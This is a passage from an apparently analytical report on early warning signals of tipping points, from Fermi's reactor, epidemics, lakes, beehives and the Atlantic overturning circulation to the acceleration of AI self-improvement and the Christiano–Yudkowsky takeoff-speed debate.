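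The number of passes a shock takes to fade is also roughly proportional to 1/(1 − k) when k is close to 1. The returns fall to 37% of the original shock after about ten passes at k = 0.9, and after about a hundred at k = 0.99. They never fade at k = 1, the point of ignition, where growth begins to sustain itself.

Here the recovery rate falls roughly in proportion to 1 − k rather than to a square root, so less of the slowing comes at the very end. The total, 1/(1 − k), also measures how close the loop is to ignition, and an observer can sometimes use it without timing any recovery.

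### Predicting the critical size of the first reactor

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that can split further nuclei. The loop gain, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago built the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, one layer at a time. Each layer raised k, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

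Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and these supplied constant small shocks. Each one started a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, so the neutron count would become infinite at k = 1. To avoid extrapolating a curve that rises to infinity, the group used the inverse of the count, which falls to zero. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity, to allow for the part of the rise that came from size alone. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the results below.

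| Layers built | Foil activity, counts per minute | Radius squared divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The last column reaches zero at about layer 56. A straight line through the values at layers 25 and 36 would have predicted layer 50, and one through layers 51 and 54 gives layer 56. The early prediction was six layers too low, which is an error in the safe direction. The group stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers removed.

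Forecasts based on separate tests of the materials were less accurate. According to the U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. Measuring the response of the whole loop showed that it was closer to critical than measurements of its parts had suggested.

The reactor, which first ran on 2 December 1942, also responded more slowly near the critical point. Its operators controlled it with cadmium strips, which absorbed neutrons. When a strip was a centimetre from its critical position, the neutron level took about four hours to respond, and the response time was inversely proportional to the distance. Growth just past the critical position was equally slow. The level doubled every minute only when all the cadmium was out. Fermi attributed the slow response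 to the small percentage of neutrons that nuclei emit after a delay. Those neutrons lengthen the average pass around the loop, which made the reactor easy to control by hand.

Fermi's group had advantages that most observers of a feedback loop lack. The supply of spontaneous neutrons was steady, and the builders could stop adding layers while they waited for a reading.

### Outbreaks near the epidemic threshold

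In an epidemic, k is the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. When k is below 1, a traveller who brings in the disease starts a chain of infections that dies out. *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) describes slowing down as a change in how fast such chains die out.

The table shows the author's own calculations for outbreaks that each start from one case. They assume that infections happen independently and at random.

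| Reproduction number | Average cases per outbreak | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching a tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 12% |

As the reproduction number approaches 1, outbreaks become longer and larger on average, and their sizes vary much more. Most remain small even at 0.9, where about 41% of imported cases infect nobody and a few large outbreaks account for much of the average. This variation makes the signal harder to measure as it gets stronger. Estimating the average size with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 outbreaks at a reproduction number of 0.5 and about 900 at 0.9.

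A small drop in immunity can bring a disease close to the threshold at which it can spread. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* simulated a measles-like disease in five models, the most detailed of which followed individual people. Vaccine uptake fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years, and the disease could spread once immunity dropped below about 90%. The simulations showed evidence of slowing down before the disease returned. If the threshold is exactly 90%, the reproduction number is 0.8 when 92% of people are immune and 0.9 when 91% are. Losing that one percentage point of immunity doubles the average outbreak from 5 cases to 10, so outbreak sizes can reveal a change that is easy to miss in vaccination figures.

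### Slowing down in AI research

AI capability keeps rising, so it can return to a trend but not to a fixed level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies what happens to a small lead over that trend. Suppose a lucky discovery makes AI software 1% better than expected. The lead erodes because researchers have used up some of the easier ideas early, but it also renews itself because better software does more research. Burtsev's reproduction number is the ratio of renewal to erosion, and this report uses it as the loop gain k. In the basic equation for a fully automated loop, it equals r, the returns to research effort.

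Let g be the growth rate of software quality, β the exponent for how much harder ideas get, and D the delay before better software contributes to research. Burtsev's result near k = 1 then implies that a lead falls to 37% of its original size after a time of about

(1/(β · g) + k · D) / (1 − k)

The following figures are the author's own calculations from Burtsev's full equation, with software doubling every 4.5 months, β = 1.01 and a delay of three months. Without feedback, a lead halves in 4.5 months. With feedback, halving takes 14 months at k = 0.6, 31 months at k = 0.8 and more than five years at k = 0.9.

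Cunningham and colleagues' estimate puts k at about 0.6. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises capability by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point raises the productivity of AI research by 9%, research becomes about 1.5 times as productive. But efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that after efficiency doubles, keeping the same pace of progress takes twice the effort. A factor of 1.5 is about 0.6 of the doubling needed. At 15% per point, productivity would double, which is why they place the threshold there.

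If those figures are roughly right, AI research recovers too slowly for the standard statistics to work. They require conditions to change much more slowly than the system recovers, but the automated share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in about five months, while a lead takes 14 months to halve. Data are also too scarce. An observer who has only natural fluctuations to go on and wants 5% error either way needs a record about 60 recovery times long to distinguish a recovery rate from one half as fast. At k = 0.6 that is more than a century, even with perfect readings and constant conditions.

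The pace of research also affects recovery. If research ran twice as fast while k rose from 0.6 to 0.7, a lead would halve in about 13 months instead of 14, so recovery would speed up slightly even as ignition approached. If research ran at half speed and k stayed at 0.6, a lead would take more than two years to halve, and an observer might raise a false alarm. Measuring recovery in software doublings instead of months would remove much of this distortion.

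Deliberate experiments are more promising than waiting for natural shocks. Scheffer and colleagues consider recovery from a small test disturbance the most direct indicator, and the randomised computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose could serve as such a disturbance. Researchers can also try to measure the loop gain itself. Cunningham and colleagues argue that estimating it, tracking it over time and extrapolating to the point where it reaches 1 may be the most important empirical task in this field. Fermi's group did something similar, but AI researchers have to calculate the loop gain from uncertain estimates of its parts, a method that gave the wrong critical height for the reactor.

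A measurement at one company could also miss feedback that passes through others. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can sustain growth together even if none could do so alone. For example, suppose each of two companies has a gain of 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Each would measure only its own 0.6 and see a fading loop, but the gain of the pair is 1.1.

### Before and after ignition

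Slowing recovery and shrinking doubling times are signs of different phases of the same loop. An alarm based on slowing recovery could in principle go off before the acceleration begins, so the warning time would include the whole acceleration.

| | Slowing recovery | Shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| When it can warn | Before ignition, while k is below 1 | After ignition, while growth accelerates |
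| What it needs | A stable state or trend, and shocks that fade much faster than k changes | A consistent measure of capability, and preferably a record from before the acceleration |
| What it measures | How far the loop is from sustaining itself | How fast growth is accelerating and, if the growth law is known, how much time is left |
| What it misses | Rapid changes in k, feedback through other companies, and how strong growth will be after ignition | The approach to ignition, and accelerations made up of a few large discoveries |
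| What can cause a false alarm | A slower pace of research, or larger and longer-lasting shocks | A single jump in pace, a run of lucky discoveries, or the choice of scale |

Neither signal works well close to ignition. A lead takes years to fade when k is just below 1 and grows just as slowly when k is just above 1. At k = 1.1, it takes more than five years to double if the pace and k stay the same. Burtsev concludes that a loop that has only just become self-sustaining may be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration. He also shows that ignition may not lead to anything extreme. In one of his scenarios, the loop gain rises slightly above 1 and then falls back as ideas get harder to find. Observers have plenty of time if k stays near 1, but if it rises quickly from 0.6 to 1.4, slowing recovery will probably give no usable warning, and they will have to rely on shrinking doubling times.

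## How tipping-point warning signals have performed

Rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings) are useful warnings only if they appear early enough to act on and seldom appear when no tipping point is near. They have often worked in simulations and controlled experiments but have performed much worse in records from lakes and beehives. Even a signal that works gives less time to act when the system approaches its threshold quickly.

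### A faster driver leaves less time

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, measured how warning time depends on how fast a system approaches its tipping point. They used a Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. Heat and sound in the duct reinforce each other, and above about 600 watts of heating the quiet air starts to oscillate loudly. They raised the heater voltage steadily, at rates from a few millivolts to 240 millivolts a second, and recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second.

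The alarm came when the autocorrelation reached 0.4, and warning time ran from then until the oscillations were growing fastest. It followed a power law:

warning time ∝ (ramp speed)^(−0.76)

The exponent has a margin of ±0.10. For a second indicator, the Hurst exponent, which measures how persistent the fluctuations are, the corresponding exponent was −0.84 ± 0.08. A ramp ten times as fast therefore left 17% of the warning time with the first indicator and 14% with the second. The exponents were almost the same at other alarm thresholds.

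If the alarm and the oscillations had each started at a fixed voltage, the exponent would have been −1. The measured exponent was weaker, probably because a rapidly heated tube stays quiet for a while after losing stability. At 120 millivolts a second, the oscillations began about 470 watts late. Measured in heating power, the faster ramps gave an earlier warning, but the power rose so quickly that less time remained.

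Suppose a signal gives twelve months' warning and people need six months to respond. With the tube's exponents, the same signal would give about two months' warning if the driver moved ten times as fast, which would be too short because people would still need six months. The exact exponents may not apply elsewhere, since a mathematical model of the tube gave different ones, but warning time also fell as a power of the ramp speed in the model.

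Variance gave almost no warning in this experiment because it rose only when the oscillations did. Autocorrelation and the Hurst exponent gave no false alarms when the power was constant, but those runs were an easy test because they were far below the threshold.

### Counting only the collapses

Researchers can repeat a laboratory experiment, but they usually find historical examples by looking for systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that choosing examples this way can make a warning signal look better than it is. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations still collapsed by chance.

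Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more in the records leading up to those collapses than in randomly chosen records. A stable population tends to return to its normal size, so it can reach the threshold only through a quick run of losses. Such a run makes successive readings more alike and spreads them further from the average, so the apparent warning was the beginning of the collapse.

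Suppose that 1,000 lakes are all stable, but 50 collapse by chance, 30 of them after showing a rising signal. Of the 950 lakes that survive, 190 show the same signal. A researcher who studies only the collapses finds the signal in 60% of them and may wrongly conclude that the lakes were losing stability. A lake manager who acts on every rising signal gets 220 alarms, and no collapse follows 190 of them. The other 30 may come too late to help, because those lakes are already collapsing.

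*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability rose before every known financial market crash it examined, but it also found seven strong rises that no crash followed. Dakos and colleagues found slower fluctuations before eight ancient climate shifts, but those records were of interest because the climate had shifted, so they do not show how often fluctuations slow without a shift.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an equation for a system approaching a tipping point. This method detected no approaching tipping point in any of the 266 collapses, though they warn that the bias can affect it too. Repeated experiments avoid this bias because researchers see every trial, including those in which nothing happens.

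### Lakes and beehives

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on both stable and collapsing systems, using long plankton records from nine lakes. It treated the plant and animal plankton in each lake as separate communities, making 18 in all. Only four had gone through the kind of transition that critical slowing down should precede. Some of the others had changed abruptly, but in ways for which the theory predicts no such warning.

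The test covered 44 plankton series heading for a transition and 242 that were not. For each method, O'Brien and colleagues chose the data cleaning that worked best on the lakes that did tip, which favoured the signals. The best method combined several plankton series and added each new reading to the whole record so far. It classified 71% of cases correctly with yearly data and 59% with monthly data, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the yearly result had a 95% range of 47% to 87%, so it could have been chance. The traditional method, which follows one series through a moving window of fixed length, was right 29% of the time with yearly data.

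One version of EWSNet, a machine-learning program, detected 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data but also raised a false alarm for 80% of the series with no approaching transition. About 15% of the series in the test were approaching a transition, so an alarm would raise the probability of one only to about 17%.

Beehives allowed a cleaner comparison because researchers knew which colonies were under stress. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five almost free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

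The table shows how well trends in three indicators separated collapsing hives from surviving ones. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive shows a stronger warning trend than a randomly chosen surviving hive, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
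| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only ten hives, these scores are rough, but the simplest indicator did best. Even so, the mean-temperature threshold that best separated surviving hives from collapsed ones eventually raised an alarm in all five survivors. With daily data, it missed two of the five hives that collapsed. Some alarms came several weeks before a hive's temperature pattern changed, but nobody recorded exactly when the colonies died, so the warning time before collapse is unknown.

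The colony models that Proverbio and colleagues studied do recover more slowly from disturbances before they collapse, as the theory predicts. But in simulations the trend took about 1,600 days to become detectable, and an infested colony can collapse within one or two years. A one-year record gave no lasting signal, however frequent the readings were. Extra readings add little when the colony has hardly had time to recover between them.

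### A missing signal is weak evidence of safety

An ocean or an economy can fluctuate in many ways at once, and perhaps only one of them is losing stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen showed in their September 2026 paper that the stable fluctuations can then hide the warning signal until the tipping point is very close. These fluctuations also distort any estimate of the time left. Suppose conditions move steadily toward a tipping point 100 years away, and the stable fluctuations start with ten times the variance of the unstable part. After 75 years, the variance of the unstable part has doubled, but the total variance has risen by only 9%. By the report author's calculation from the paper's formulas, an observer who overlooks the stable part would conclude that 84% of the distance remains and would expect the tipping point in about 395 years instead of 25.

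Whether a warning appears also depends on which variable an observer measures. In a system with momentum, the position recovers ever more slowly near the threshold, but the speed does not, so an observer who measures only speed sees no warning. Slowly varying shocks make the variance rise faster, but they also make successive readings so similar that an observer needs a longer record to measure the rise. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a missing signal does not show that a system is far from its tipping point.

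### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known attempt to date a future tipping point concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 instead. The paper subtracted twice the global average from the temperature in the subpolar North Atlantic to remove the effect of global warming.

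They assumed that the circulation follows the valley equation from the previous section. They also assumed that conditions were steady until an onset date, then moved toward the threshold at a constant rate. The best-fitting onset was 1924. Variance and autocorrelation, which they calculated over 50-year windows, left their normal range around 1970. That year is the middle of a window, so an observer would have needed data up to about 1995 to see the change, some 70 years after onset.

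Extrapolating the variance to the tipping point gave a date of 2057. A second method, which fits the equation to the whole record without windows, gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. These are corrected figures, and the original range was 2025 to 2095, according to *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) reported two coding errors in an archive entry titled *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, and the journal then published their *Author Correction* (2025).

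Their 2023 paper also shows that the period for a reliable warning can be short. The author calculates from its figures that a 50-year window can reveal the rise in variance only from about 60 years before the tipping point. In the last 20 years, a chance fluctuation would probably cause the collapse before observers could collect another 50 years of data. Autocorrelation was a weaker signal than variance here, needing about 75 years of data instead of 50, but it was much the better signal in the Rijke tube.

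The estimated date also depends heavily on how the temperature record is adjusted for global warming. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen got 2065 when they subtracted the global average twice, 2123 (95% range 2075 to 2288) when they subtracted it once, and 2068 when they subtracted it three times. They prefer subtracting it twice because the result best matches more direct estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004.

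Niklas Boers, who models the Earth system at the Technical University of Munich, told Science Media Centre Spain in 2023 that he accepted the evidence that the circulation had lost stability over the past century. He rejected the date because the "uncertainties are too high to reliably estimate a time of tipping". He criticised the simplified model and the data. The coverage of sea temperature measurements has changed greatly since 1870, and the way researchers fill the gaps can change the variance. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) adds that 50-year windows are too long for the available records. The 2023 record spans about 150 years, so it contains only three non-overlapping windows.

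Morr and eight co-authors published another direct critique in April 2026. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen do not appear to have replied. Their September 2026 paper does not cite the critique and still recommends the method that produced the 2065 date. Their new result complicates the dispute, because hidden stable fluctuations would make the estimated date too late, while errors in the temperature data could move it either way.

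The evidence that the circulation has lost stability is stronger than the evidence for any particular collapse date. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* used a reconstruction that combines ocean measurements with a model and estimated a collapse in 2050, but it warns that the agreement with the earlier estimate may be a coincidence. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that none of the climate models in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century. Such models may overstate the circulation's stability.

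One alternative is to monitor a physical process instead of general statistics. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) in a detailed climate model and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which part of the record they analysed. They propose monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In the simulation, this flow reached its minimum about 10 to 40 years before the tipping point.

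### What the successes share

The signals have worked best when the driver moved slowly, data were plentiful and researchers already knew what kind of transition to expect. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found them in a climate model with added fresh water. The signals appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but detecting them required about 550 years of monitoring. Measurements of the real circulation cover little more than two decades.

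Warning signals worked outside the laboratory in a Wisconsin lake. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish until the food web changed. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the change approached. Because the team controlled the pressure, they knew what was pushing the lake toward a transition and could take measurements throughout.

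In the Rijke tube, a one-second window covered at least 100 oscillations, so the researchers could measure the air's behaviour many times before conditions changed much. AI research recovers far more slowly. A company could hold the automated share of its research constant to take a measurement, as Fermi's group did when it stopped adding layers, but at a loop gain of 0.6 a single lead would take more than a year to halve.

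## Jumps that give no warning

Shrinking doubling times and slow recovery can warn only of changes that build up gradually. A system can also change abruptly while every measurement being taken looks normal. Sometimes no measurement could have predicted the date. In other cases there is a precursor in something nobody is monitoring, so better monitoring would help.

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts tipping points by cause. Critical slowing down is characteristic of bifurcation-induced tipping, in which a slow change in conditions removes the stable state. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations carry a system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state moves faster than the system can follow. AI research could also jump because of one very large discovery, or because automation crosses a threshold that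 measures of output do not show.

### Chance escapes from a stable state

A rare run of random pushes can carry a ball out of a valley that is still deep. If conditions stay the same, an escape is equally likely every week, so earlier data can't help predict when it will happen. When Boettiger and Hastings simulated chance collapses, the apparent warnings came from collapses that had already begun.

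The average wait for an escape depends on the height of the hill and the strength of the pushes. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, use a standard formula for the escape rate. For the valley equation dx/dt = μ − x², it gives

average wait = (π/√μ) · e^(ΔU/D), with ΔU = (4/3) · μ^(3/2)

Here ΔU is the height of the hill above the valley floor and D is the strength of the noise. The formula is accurate when D is much smaller than ΔU.

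Chekroun and Lucarini stress that recovery and the risk of escape are separate quantities. As μ falls, the recovery rate shrinks in proportion to √μ, and the height of the hill in proportion to μ^(3/2). Suppose that D is 0.1, μ starts at 1, and a disturbance takes a week to fade to 37% of its original size. By the author's calculation, the average wait for an escape is about 74,000 years. If μ then falls by half, recovery takes ten days instead of seven, which would be hard to notice in a short record, but the average wait drops to 19 years.

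### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

Greenland's ice records more than twenty abrupt warmings during the last ice age, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events, each followed later by an abrupt cooling. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no rise in variance before these events and took this as evidence that random fluctuations caused them. Others have disputed this. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events via the volcanic climate response*, lists studies that found warning signals in averages over all the events or in slower fluctuations, and one that found falling variability. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) calls the conclusions "deeply divided".

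Lohmann tried a more direct test, using large volcanic eruptions as natural disturbances because they temporarily cool the climate. Lohmann averaged the effects of hundreds of eruptions on eight quantities measured in one ice core, including oxygen isotopes, dust and sodium. If the climate was losing stability, eruptions shortly before a transition should have had larger and longer effects than earlier ones. Three of the eight quantities showed this before the coolings, but none did before the warmings.

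The variance of natural fluctuations rose before both kinds of transition in almost all of the eight quantities. Part of the rise before the warmings could come from the ice itself, because snowfall tended to increase during cold periods and thicker yearly layers preserve rapid fluctuations better. Lohmann estimates that this could raise the variance by up to 8% with no change in the climate. The observed rises were mostly larger, but they came without the slower recovery that should have accompanied them, and Lohmann has little confidence that the warmings had any precursor of this type.

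The missing slowdown does not prove that the warmings happened by chance. Eruptions may have triggered some of them before the climate had fully lost stability. The warmings may also be part of a self-sustaining cycle, and Lohmann cites evidence that they were predictable well in advance, which purely random events would not be. So a precursor could have existed in some quantity other than the recovery from eruptions.

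### Conditions that move too fast

In rate-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape but slides sideways. The ball trails behind the lowest point, and if the valley moves fast enough, the hill passes underneath it. Let s be the valley's position and v its speed. In mirrored form, the model that Ashwin and colleagues use is

dx/dt = μ − (x − s)²

Writing y = x − s for the ball's position relative to the valley gives

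dy/dt = (μ − v) − y²

Moving the valley at speed v therefore affects the ball just as lowering μ by v would in a stationary valley. If v stays above μ, the ball cannot keep up, even though the valley is as deep as it was at the start.

Ritchie and Sieber (2015) give peat soil as an example in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*. In their model, the soil has a stable state at every fixed temperature, so no temperature is dangerous in itself, but warming faster than a critical rate makes the soil release a sharp burst of carbon.

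If v rises slowly, the ball recovers more and more slowly relative to the moving valley, and the usual indicators can work. Ritchie and Sieber studied a harder case, in which the valley speeds up and stops again within a few recovery times. Its top speed is almost three times the highest speed at which the ball could stay in the valley indefinitely. Without noise the ball just stays in the valley, but with a little noise it escapes in about 36% of cases.

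Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the valley was moving fastest, and variance rose only afterward. But escapes were most likely about three recovery times after the peak speed, when the valley had completed more than 99% of its move. An observer who watched only the speed might think the danger had passed by then. Because escapes came so late, Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the indicators can still give forewarning.

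In practice, the warning would be very hard to use. Ritchie and Sieber calculated variance and autocorrelation from the full range of paths the system could take. An observer of one real system sees a single path, and three recovery times contain far too little data to estimate either quantity.

Rate-induced tipping does not describe an AI research loop in hyperbolic growth, because the loop has no stable state, but it may describe the institutions that have to keep up with AI. In the simplest model of Ashwin and colleagues, a system's lag behind steadily changing conditions equals the speed of change multiplied by the system's recovery time, and the system tips when the lag exceeds a limit. If an agency needs about six months to adapt its rules and AI software doubles every 4.5 months, the rules trail by 1.3 doublings. An agency that can tolerate a lag of three doublings would fail once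 progress ran steadily at more than 2.25 times that pace, even if it could have coped with the same capabilities had they arrived slowly. The lag is a measurable precursor of this kind of failure.

### Partial automation

A threshold can also stay hidden because people measure the output of research and not how they produce it. Suppose AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take a year then takes 1 − f of a year, so research speeds up by a factor of

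1/(1 − f)

Research is twice as fast when 50% of the work is automated, 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Automating the first half of the work saves six months on a one-year project. Going from 90% to 99% saves only about another month, but it makes research ten times as fast as it was at 90%.

Suppose f starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. After 20 months, research is only 25% faster, which errors in measuring AI progress could hide. Research is twice as fast after 50 months, ten times as fast after 90, and a hundred times as fast nine months later. Someone who tracked f would have seen it rising steadily toward 100% from the beginning.

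If the pace of progress is proportional to this speed-up, it follows the same curve as in the basic equation and blows up after 100 months. But this example contains no feedback, because f rises on a fixed schedule. Shrinking doubling times alone are therefore not enough to tell whether AI is improving itself or people are steadily handing over more of the work.

The remaining human share, 1 − f, is better to plot than f. If the last tasks are the hardest to automate, f might rise from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 94% in successive years. The human share would then halve each year and the pace of research would double, even though the yearly gains in f would shrink. Like Fermi's inverse neutron count, the human share falls towards zero as the output becomes extreme.

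The share f is difficult to measure because it has to cover all the time that research takes, including planning, waiting for experiments and checking results. If coding takes a quarter of that time and AI instantly does 80% of the coding, f is 20% and research is 1.25 times as fast. The shares of AI-written code that companies report are therefore not values of f.

### The point at which the loop switches on

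The feedback itself can appear much more abruptly than the speed-up. Better AI can shorten only the part of a project that AI does. If that part takes 8% of the remaining time, making AI 1% faster makes research only about 0.08% faster. Suppose AI works s times as fast as people. The speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

and AI's part takes up a share of the remaining time equal to

(f/s) / ((1 − f) + f/s)

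Multiplying this share by r, the returns to research effort, gives the loop gain k. The table shows the author's calculations for AI that works 100 times as fast as people, with r = 1.39 and the assumption that AI's speed rises in proportion to software quality.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI works instantly | Speed-up if AI works 100 times as fast as people | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
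| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 99.6% | 250 | 72 | 0.99 |
| 100% | unlimited | 100 | 1.39 |

At 90% automation, research is nine times as fast, but the loop is still weak because the work people still do takes up most of the time. The loop becomes self-sustaining only at about 99.6% automation. Someone who estimated the loop's strength when automation was at 90%, and assumed that it would change slowly, could be badly wrong if the last tenth of the work was automated quickly.

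The example is deliberately extreme. If people's tasks were easier to replace or skip, the gain would rise earlier. It would also be higher at every stage if better software itself raised f. In this example, research would already be more than 70 times as fast as before when ignition came. Observers would see a dramatic change, but they could not tell from the pace that growth was about to sustain itself.

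### Must a weaker loop come first?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, has made the best-known case for a gradual acceleration. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the essayist Scott Alexander, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years. Growth would therefore rise from about 3% a year to an average of 19% for four years before it reached 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of an intelligence explosion, disputed each step of Christiano's argument in 2021.

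The argument starts from the premise that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will build it first. Yudkowsky accepts that precursors nearly always exist but denies that they must come much earlier. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The premise leaves open whether the weaker AI would come five years or five days before the stronger one.

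Christiano also argues that slightly weaker AI would have nearly as large an effect, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Yudkowsky objects that having most of a technology often produces very little of its effect. Chimpanzees have brains much like those of humans but have far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. No earlier system that used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

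Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology. AI developers do try to make each system useful, so he expects them to adopt a valuable general ability as soon as it helps, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky replies that this only explains why one counterexample might not apply, and gives no reason to expect ability to change smoothly with design. He argues that human evolution shows a fairly small change in design can open up many new abilities at once.

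Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether competition would prevent a sudden jump. Christiano expects companies to invest so much in AI that they leave no very large, cheap improvements for a single project to find. He attributes the sudden progress in the board game Go to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers, and he thinks that could not happen again in an industry that already spent trillions. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system could still come from an unusual prototype that nobody had spent much on, built at the edge of the industry.

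Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is good at it. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast, and the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky answers that a small change in a feedback loop's gain can make it behave very differently. For example, a chain reaction dies out at a gain of 0.999 but grows without limit at 1.001.

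The reactor comparison supports Yudkowsky less than it seems. As Fermi's group found, the neutron count rises steeply before the threshold, and growth just past it is slow. At a gain of 1.001, the neutron count takes about 690 passes around the loop to double. Besides crossing the threshold, an abrupt takeoff would require the gain to rise well above 1 within a few passes, or the passes to be very short.

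Experience since 2021 supports Christiano's view that a weaker loop comes first. AI has taken over research work in visible stages, and each generation of coding tools has done more of it than the last. But this does not show how much time separates a weak loop from a strong one. In Chan and colleagues' central example, progress is smooth but reaches ten times its starting pace in 17 months. If that were AI's first large effect on the economy, there would not be enough time for a four-year doubling, and Christiano's prediction would be wrong even without a jump in the technology.

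### What history can show about jumps

Whether history shows sudden jumps depends on what is measured. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that even the Industrial Revolution hardly stands out on a long-run chart of British output, and credits Katja Grace with many examples of smooth progress in individual technologies. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has also searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Yudkowsky's examples of jumps include nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft and AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. An economy's output can grow smoothly while single technologies change abruptly, because each technology is a small part of the total.

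One way to compare jumps across fields is to count how many years of progress at the earlier rate each was worth, but a historical survey that does this could count a dangerous jump in a fast-moving field as minor. With AI software doubling every 4.5 months, a discovery that improved it tenfold would be worth only 15 months of progress, and a discovery worth a decade would have to improve it about a hundred-million-fold. Yet in Li and colleagues' model, one tenfold discovery uses up 59% of the expected time to the blow-up.

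### When the precursor is in another series

World output could be a particularly poor warning signal. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep it close to its trend even as AI becomes extremely powerful. For example, a company might have AI that can design a vaccine in a day, but the trials and approvals would still take months or years. Anyone watching for faster economic growth would then see no warning, although tests of the AI systems might have shown one.

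Christiano accepts that takeoff could be fast if people refused to use AI for research, or could not use it, and then suddenly began to. The AI's abilities would have improved gradually beforehand, but the pace of research would not have shown it. A secret project could also surprise outsiders, because a company's prototypes might improve steadily in secret before it released one very capable product. Tests of unreleased models and records of how companies use them could reveal such a build-up.

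If a very large discovery depends on one unexpected insight, nobody can predict it from any record of capability. There may still be some warning after the insight, because a company has to test it and train a new model, but only people who know about the tests would get that warning.

Past data can provide at most a probability for an event of this kind. Even that would be imprecise, because such discoveries are rare. If the chance of one were 14% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in twenty years.

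## What has been detected in AI progress, and how late

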